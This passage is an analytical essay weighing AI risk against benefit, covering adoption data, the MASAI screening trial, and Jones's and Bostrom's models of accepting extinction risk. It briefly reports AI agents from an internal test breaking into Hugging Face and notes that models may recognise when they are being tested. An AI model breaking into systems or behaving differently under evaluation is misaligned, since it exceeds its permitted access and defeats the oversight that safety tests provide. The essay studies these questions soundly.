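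The example of driverless cars supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about speed and control better than it supports their preference for resilience. Waymo had to get permission before each expansion, which restricted a use of AI rather than the underlying software. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept permits for taxis and oppose permits for models without contradiction. But requiring a permit for each use works only if the people behind dangerous uses apply for one.

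Another difficulty is that the core of the view rules out very little. In the guide, they describe their thesis as almost tautological for readers who already share their understanding of cause and effect. They also write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of the thesis, because it predicts slow effects even if capabilities keep growing quickly. The mathematical proofs and benchmark results of 2026 are therefore not evidence for or against it. Fast adoption in high-stakes work would be evidence against it, and so would serious harm that came before adoption.

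### How fast people are adopting AI

The share of American firms that use AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. At that rate of half a percentage point a month, the share would take almost five more years to reach 50%. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it quadruples in eight months, the same length of time in which the number of firms using AI grew by about a fifth.

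This gap is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The survey is limited, however, because it counts a firm with three employees the same as one with 300,000, and a firm that uses AI for an occasional email the same as one that has reorganized its work around the technology.

ChatGPT has spread far faster than any driverless car service could have. Less than four years after its launch, it has about 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one in seven people in the world. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is not diffusion. A company can offer a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but what matters is how many use it, for how long and for what. They point out that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. Even among doctors, many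 of whom use AI for tasks such as transcribing notes, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Those figures are now old, and the one on thinking models changed quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it began choosing the model for users, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. Most people had ignored the menu for selecting a model, and one product decision removed that obstacle. Some barriers to adoption are therefore much weaker than the ones that kept Waymo off freeways.

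A study of software developers gives a better idea of what happens after people adopt a tool. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. One explanation is that coding is only part of the work behind a release. Under the speed-up formula for AI research, if AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and releases come 1.3 times as fast, then coding was only about 36% of that work. The rest might include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing that it is ready.

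More coding activity does not necessarily mean faster coding, so the fit is rough, but the pattern supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down. The lack of a rise in downloads suggests another limit, since users have only so much time for new software, however cheap it becomes to make.

Slow adoption by firms delays most of AI's economic benefit, but it may not delay deliberate harm by individuals at all. A criminal who writes a working attack doesn't need people to download it or a cautious company to change its procedures. If one in a million of ChatGPT's weekly users attempted something seriously harmful, that would be 1,200 people.

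### What both camps predicted

*AI 2027*, also from April 2025, is a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people within a few years. In November 2025, some of its authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in writing *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025). The two groups still disagreed about the long run but agreed on several predictions for the next few years.

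| Joint prediction | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing benchmarks probably become saturated by 2028 | Ahead of schedule for some, such as FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| High scores do not mean that AI can automate real work | Supported so far |
| AI still fails at some routine tasks through at least 2029 | True so far |
| AI remains unsuitable where errors are intolerable through at least 2029 | Open, with driverless cars as a partial exception |
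| AI's economic effect becomes comparable to the internet's | Too early to judge |

The second prediction has held up well. Recent models fell short on Epoch AI's own office work, and the coding study found a similar gap in a much larger group.

Driverless cars are harder to classify. Waymo has trusted software with people's lives for hundreds of millions of miles, which looks like a counterexample to the fourth prediction. But it uses a specialised system in approved areas, with people available to help remotely. Its remaining failures, with school buses, flooded streets and construction zones, also occur in the rare situations that the joint text predicted AI would handle badly. A system can make far fewer errors than people on average and still not be reliable enough for work where even one error is too many.

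The two camps also agreed on some policies. They wanted independent audits and more openness from developers. They also wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own and to prevent unmonitored recursive self-improvement. This last policy goes further than ordinary product regulation because it applies to a company's research before there is any product.

### Uses that need no permission

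Some criticism of the view is about its name. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Narayanan expects chief executives to hand many of their big decisions to AI. A system that good would be close to human-level general intelligence, which few people would call normal. In the guide, he and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and say they never meant the effects would be small. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether its argument is right.

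A more serious problem is that driverless cars are a poor guide to how general-purpose software spreads. A driverless taxi service needs vehicles, sensors, depots and a city's consent, while a developer can release a new model to a billion people by changing a setting. Even driverless taxis can spread quickly once they have permission. Waymo went from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has removed a delay that used to give people time to learn. But they think instant deployment speeds up adoption only slightly, because habits and organisations still change slowly.

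This reply is convincing for hospitals, courts and large companies, but weaker for work that one person can do alone. A programmer can start using an AI agent without a committee's approval, and so can someone who wants to commit fraud.

Attackers are the clearest exception to the argument that costly errors slow adoption. A driverless taxi company expands slowly because each mistake costs it money and may lose it its permit. An attacker who can move on to another target loses little by failing, so the unreliability that keeps careful organisations from using AI hardly slows attackers down.

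Narayanan and Kapoor answer that defences belong at the point of attack. A model writing an email usually lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter or a bank can check the message's source and the request it contains. They also expect the same tools to help defenders, as earlier bug-finding programs did. This is a good argument for investing in such defences, but they may not be ready in time, because the defenders are often the slow institutions that the theory describes. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for its own work may also take years to replace the old computers that AI helps criminals to attack. Slow adoption can therefore make misuse worse by leaving attackers ahead of their targets.

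AI developers are the other exception, because they use their strongest models inside the company months before any customer does. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test. One could call such a test a kind of deployment, since the agents had tools and a route to the internet. The principle would then hold, but it would be less reassuring, because the test didn't require persuading a buyer or asking a regulator, the steps that usually slow deployment.

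The incident partly supports their claim that control is not very hard, because standard security practice would probably have stopped the agents. But one of the best-resourced developers in the world failed to apply that practice. The taxi business had an outside authority that could check the repairs and refuse permission, while no comparable authority oversaw OpenAI's test.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the central question is whether AI can improve itself quickly. If it can, a company could produce far more capable systems internally while the rest of the economy was still adopting old ones. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, because a system cannot overcome external obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI by improving its own design. It would still need chips, real-world data and people willing to give it access. These obstacles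 slow AI research less than they slow changes to hospitals or power grids, because much of the research happens on computers the developer already owns, with staff eager to use the newest model. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

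## Medical gains weighed against the risk of catastrophe

The strongest argument for accepting AI's growing dangers is its potential benefit to medicine. Driverless cars already prevent injuries, but disease and ageing kill far more people than crashes do. A technology that greatly reduced deaths from disease and ageing could be worth a serious risk.

### A measured gain in breast screening

Some of the best evidence of a medical benefit comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, according to Lund University, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

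| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The others come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, or about one extra for every 700 women. It also cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44.2%, which is valuable because breast radiologists are in short supply.

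The trial's main measure was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which screening had failed to catch. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers aimed to show that AI was at most 20% worse than standard reading, and the interval's upper limit of 18% just meets that test.

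AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.21 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening, so finding them early helps, but others might never have caused trouble, and treating those only does harm. A panel of specialists, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but these results don't measure deaths, so they don't show how many lives AI saved.

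MASAI is also weak evidence for building more capable frontier models. Almost all the women joined the trial before ChatGPT came out, and software that reads mammograms can't break into a company's network. A country could use such software in every hospital and still slow down frontier AI. Supporters of frontier models need to justify the risks with benefits that only much more general systems could bring.

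### What Amodei forecasts

*Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes such benefits in biology, neuroscience, economic development, governance and people's sense of meaning. Amodei's central prediction, which Manton (2024) quotes in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, is that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He expects cures for most diseases and suggests that life expectancy could double to 150.

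All of this is a forecast. Shimabukuro (2026) emphasises that the 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which Amodei means systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. The website AI for Less Suffering points out that Amodei calls his figures guesses.

Amodei allows for the time that animal experiments and clinical trials take, but those delays could still be the weak point of the prediction. MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its final report, partly because the researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers screening had missed. A better AI model could not have shortened that wait. If a treatment needs several trials of that length in sequence, a decade is barely enough to test it, although researchers could test many treatments at once.

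The forecast for life expectancy looks weaker. Amodei calls a doubling "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the 20th century. But much of that rise came from preventing deaths in childhood, which can add little more where few children die. Reaching 150 would require medicine to slow or reverse ageing, which nobody has yet done in people.

Amodei writes in the essay that most people underestimate both how good and how bad AI's effects could be, and that he focuses on the risks because they stand between humanity and a very good future. He does not offer the essay as a reply to people who worry about AI. His position leaves open how much risk such a future would be worth.

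### How Jones weighs growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies that question in a simple mathematical model. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, society chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer but carries a fixed chance of human extinction, which he sets at 1% in his main example. Society should stop when the next year's growth is no longer worth the next year's risk, which happens when:

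value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad for each person as losing 6% of consumption, while the AI adds 10%, so society should start using it. As people get richer, however, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the ratio of the value of a year of life to yearly consumption rises. Society should stop using the AI when that ratio reaches 10, because the 1% risk then cancels out the 10% gain.

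How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which describes how much wellbeing people get from a given level of consumption, c:

utility = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes living better than that. The curvature, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and utility can't rise above ū however much people consume.

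The two curvatures lead to very different choices. With today's consumption set at 1:

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life, relative to consumption | 6 + log c | 7c − 1 |
| Consumption at which it reaches 10 | About 55 | 11/7, or about 1.57 |
| Years of 10% growth needed | 40 | 4.5 |
| Total risk of extinction | 1 − e^(−0.40) = 33% | 1 − e^(−0.045) = 4% |

With the first curvature, society should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. With the second, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target ratio falls from 10 to 5, which is below today's 6, so society should never switch the AI on under either curvature.

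A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start, and lets AI lengthen lives as well as raise incomes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 100. AI that also improves medicine halves the death rate, so people live to 200 on average. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept:

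| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, while doubling lifespans raises it to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra dollars do. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, because both change life expectancy.

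Most economists use curvatures above 1, which makes the argument for accepting a large risk depend almost entirely on longer lives. But the doubling of life expectancy is among the least certain parts of Amodei's forecast. If AI made people rich and cured some diseases but did not slow ageing, the acceptable risk would be much closer to 5% than to 30%.

### Counting the deaths that a delay would cost

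The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make AI risk a public concern with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that refusing to build superintelligence is also deadly, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines is safe.

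His simplest model counts only the remaining years of people now alive. They can expect about 40 more years on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy as long as:

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

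Few people would launch at a 97% risk if waiting could make the system safer, so Bostrom also models when to launch. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but some people who could have benefited die in the meantime. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best wait in his model is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is more than nine years, and if it starts at 5%, it is best to launch immediately. In each case, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to just under 19%, or immediately if it starts lower.

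These waits are probably too short, because the model's death rate is too high. The model turns an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. But 170,000 deaths a day amount to about 0.76% of the world's population a year, since most people alive today are decades from death. At that rate, the best time to launch under the same formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6%. For a starting risk of 20%, the wait grows from eight months to about 11 years. The exact wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

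Bostrom's more detailed models favour moving quickly towards superintelligence and then pausing before fully releasing it, a plan he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system, so the best pause is often between a few months and a few years.

Even on his own terms, a short pause would cause the deaths of only a small share of the world's population. If superintelligence could have prevented every death, a 60-day delay, the shortest Amodei proposes for the industry between one model and the next, would lead to at most about 10 million deaths, or roughly one person in 800. The delay would on average save more people than it killed if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point.

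### Future generations

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out people not yet born. He presents this as one perspective among several, and in a forum reply about the paper he calls it a possible component of "a more plausible complex view". In earlier work, he found that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that the paper's view implies that any earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of living for centuries. One critic imagines asking a politician about a world in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily to the end. Most politicians would surely call that a catastrophe, even though it would not shorten anyone's life. Bostrom replies that governments put much more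 weight on current citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. He is right about how governments spend money, but they can give future people less weight and still care whether any exist.

Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also doubles lifespans, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. In a simpler example with a constant number of births and no discounting of the future, he gets an acceptable risk of 50%.

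These high limits assume that without AI, people would never live longer than they do now. Suppose instead that humanity has 10,000 years ahead of it and that ordinary medicine would double lifespans a century from now. AI would then improve only the first 100 of those years, while extinction would eliminate all 10,000. In Jones's simpler example, the acceptable risk would fall from 50% to 0.5%. For anyone who cares about the distant future, how much sooner AI would bring a cure therefore matters much more than the value of the cure itself.

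### Who takes the risk

Unlike a patient offered surgery, people could not opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ, and that those who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that poor people should accept larger gambles than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to the poor.

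Real people may not want what is best for them according to the models. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, should gain more than most people from an early launch. But in *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

Adding up expected years of life also ignores how those years are distributed. Under Bostrom's simplest rule, killing 97% of humanity for certain would be acceptable if the other 3% could then live for 1,400 years, since the average would still rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would call that monstrous. A 97% chance that everyone dies is fairer, because everyone faces the same odds, but the first case shows that a higher average is not enough to justify a gamble with other people's lives.

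In practice, a few companies and governments control the pace of AI development, rather than a neutral planner. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be good for humanity. Companies also earn money from a successful launch but would bear only a tiny part of the loss from a catastrophe.

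### Waiting to learn more

Medical researchers rarely have to choose between using a treatment on everyone and abandoning it. The MASAI researchers checked the results for safety after the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that AI had by then found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard reading, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The researchers could have stopped if AI had done badly, and they got a clearer answer by continuing.

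Jones's model has no such option, although he acknowledges that delaying may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. An error in his code caused it to miss some of the best solutions, and the corrected version recommends pauses in cases where the first version did not. One programming mistake changed the advice, which is a good reason to treat precise recommendations from such models with caution.

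Bostrom also models safety tests, with developers launching sooner if a system passes and later if it fails. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5% but adds a year and a half to the wait. In another, it shortens the wait by about two years, because developers no longer have to delay systems that turn out to be fairly safe. Testing helps only if the tests are informative, and they are less informative when models recognise that they are being tested.

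A pause could also backfire. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, causing a sudden leap in capability when it ended. He also worries that a temporary ban could become permanent. These dangers depend heavily on who pauses and how. A leading company that gives up a few months of its lead to pause avoids most of them, while a worldwide ban would need strong enforcement for years.

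Society can also spend money to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Jones cites a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that value, removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each such person, or two and a half years of average consumption. Spending even a small part of that on safety research would make sense if the research had a fair chance of working.

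### The numbers behind the gamble

Jones describes his two yearly extinction risks, 1% and 2%, as "completely made up" and chose them to illustrate how the model works. When γ is 1, the advice is to use AI for 40 years if the risk is 1% and not to use it if the risk is 2%. Nobody has data that could distinguish between these risks, so the model can't be used to determine which advice to follow.

The uncertainty in current estimates is far wider than that. Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. That is above every limit in Jones's table for a γ of 2 or 3, though a takeover might not kill everyone. A 1% risk is below all of those limits. Two people could agree on the value of life, the benefits of AI and every equation in the model, and still reach opposite conclusions because they assume different levels of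 risk, which neither can measure.

The estimates of benefit are not much firmer. No trial has tested a treatment that lets people live to 150, let alone 1,400. Superintelligence could also lead to outcomes other than death or long life. A critic of Bostrom's paper points out that it could leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controlled it, which some would consider worse than death.

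### Why danger and net benefit can rise together

Evidence that AI does good cannot show that it isn't becoming more dangerous, because net benefit is the difference between two quantities that can both grow. Jones expects them to, since an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity. With invented figures:

| Systems | Benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit |
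|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Current | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Next | 130 | 60 | 70 |

Expected harm rises twentyfold from the older systems to the current ones, yet people are far better off. It is therefore a mistake to cite the harm as proof that AI has made the world worse, or the benefit as proof that the danger has not grown. With the next systems, benefits rise again and still exceed the harm, but the harm rises by more, so people would be better off keeping the current systems. Showing that AI does more good than harm overall is therefore not enough to justify building the next model.

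A record of benefits is also poor evidence about rare disasters. If AI carried a 1% chance of human extinction each year, humanity would still have about a 90% chance of surviving ten years. Over that decade, AI could help hospitals find thousands of cancers earlier, and every published study could report a benefit. The record would look much the same if the yearly risk were zero.
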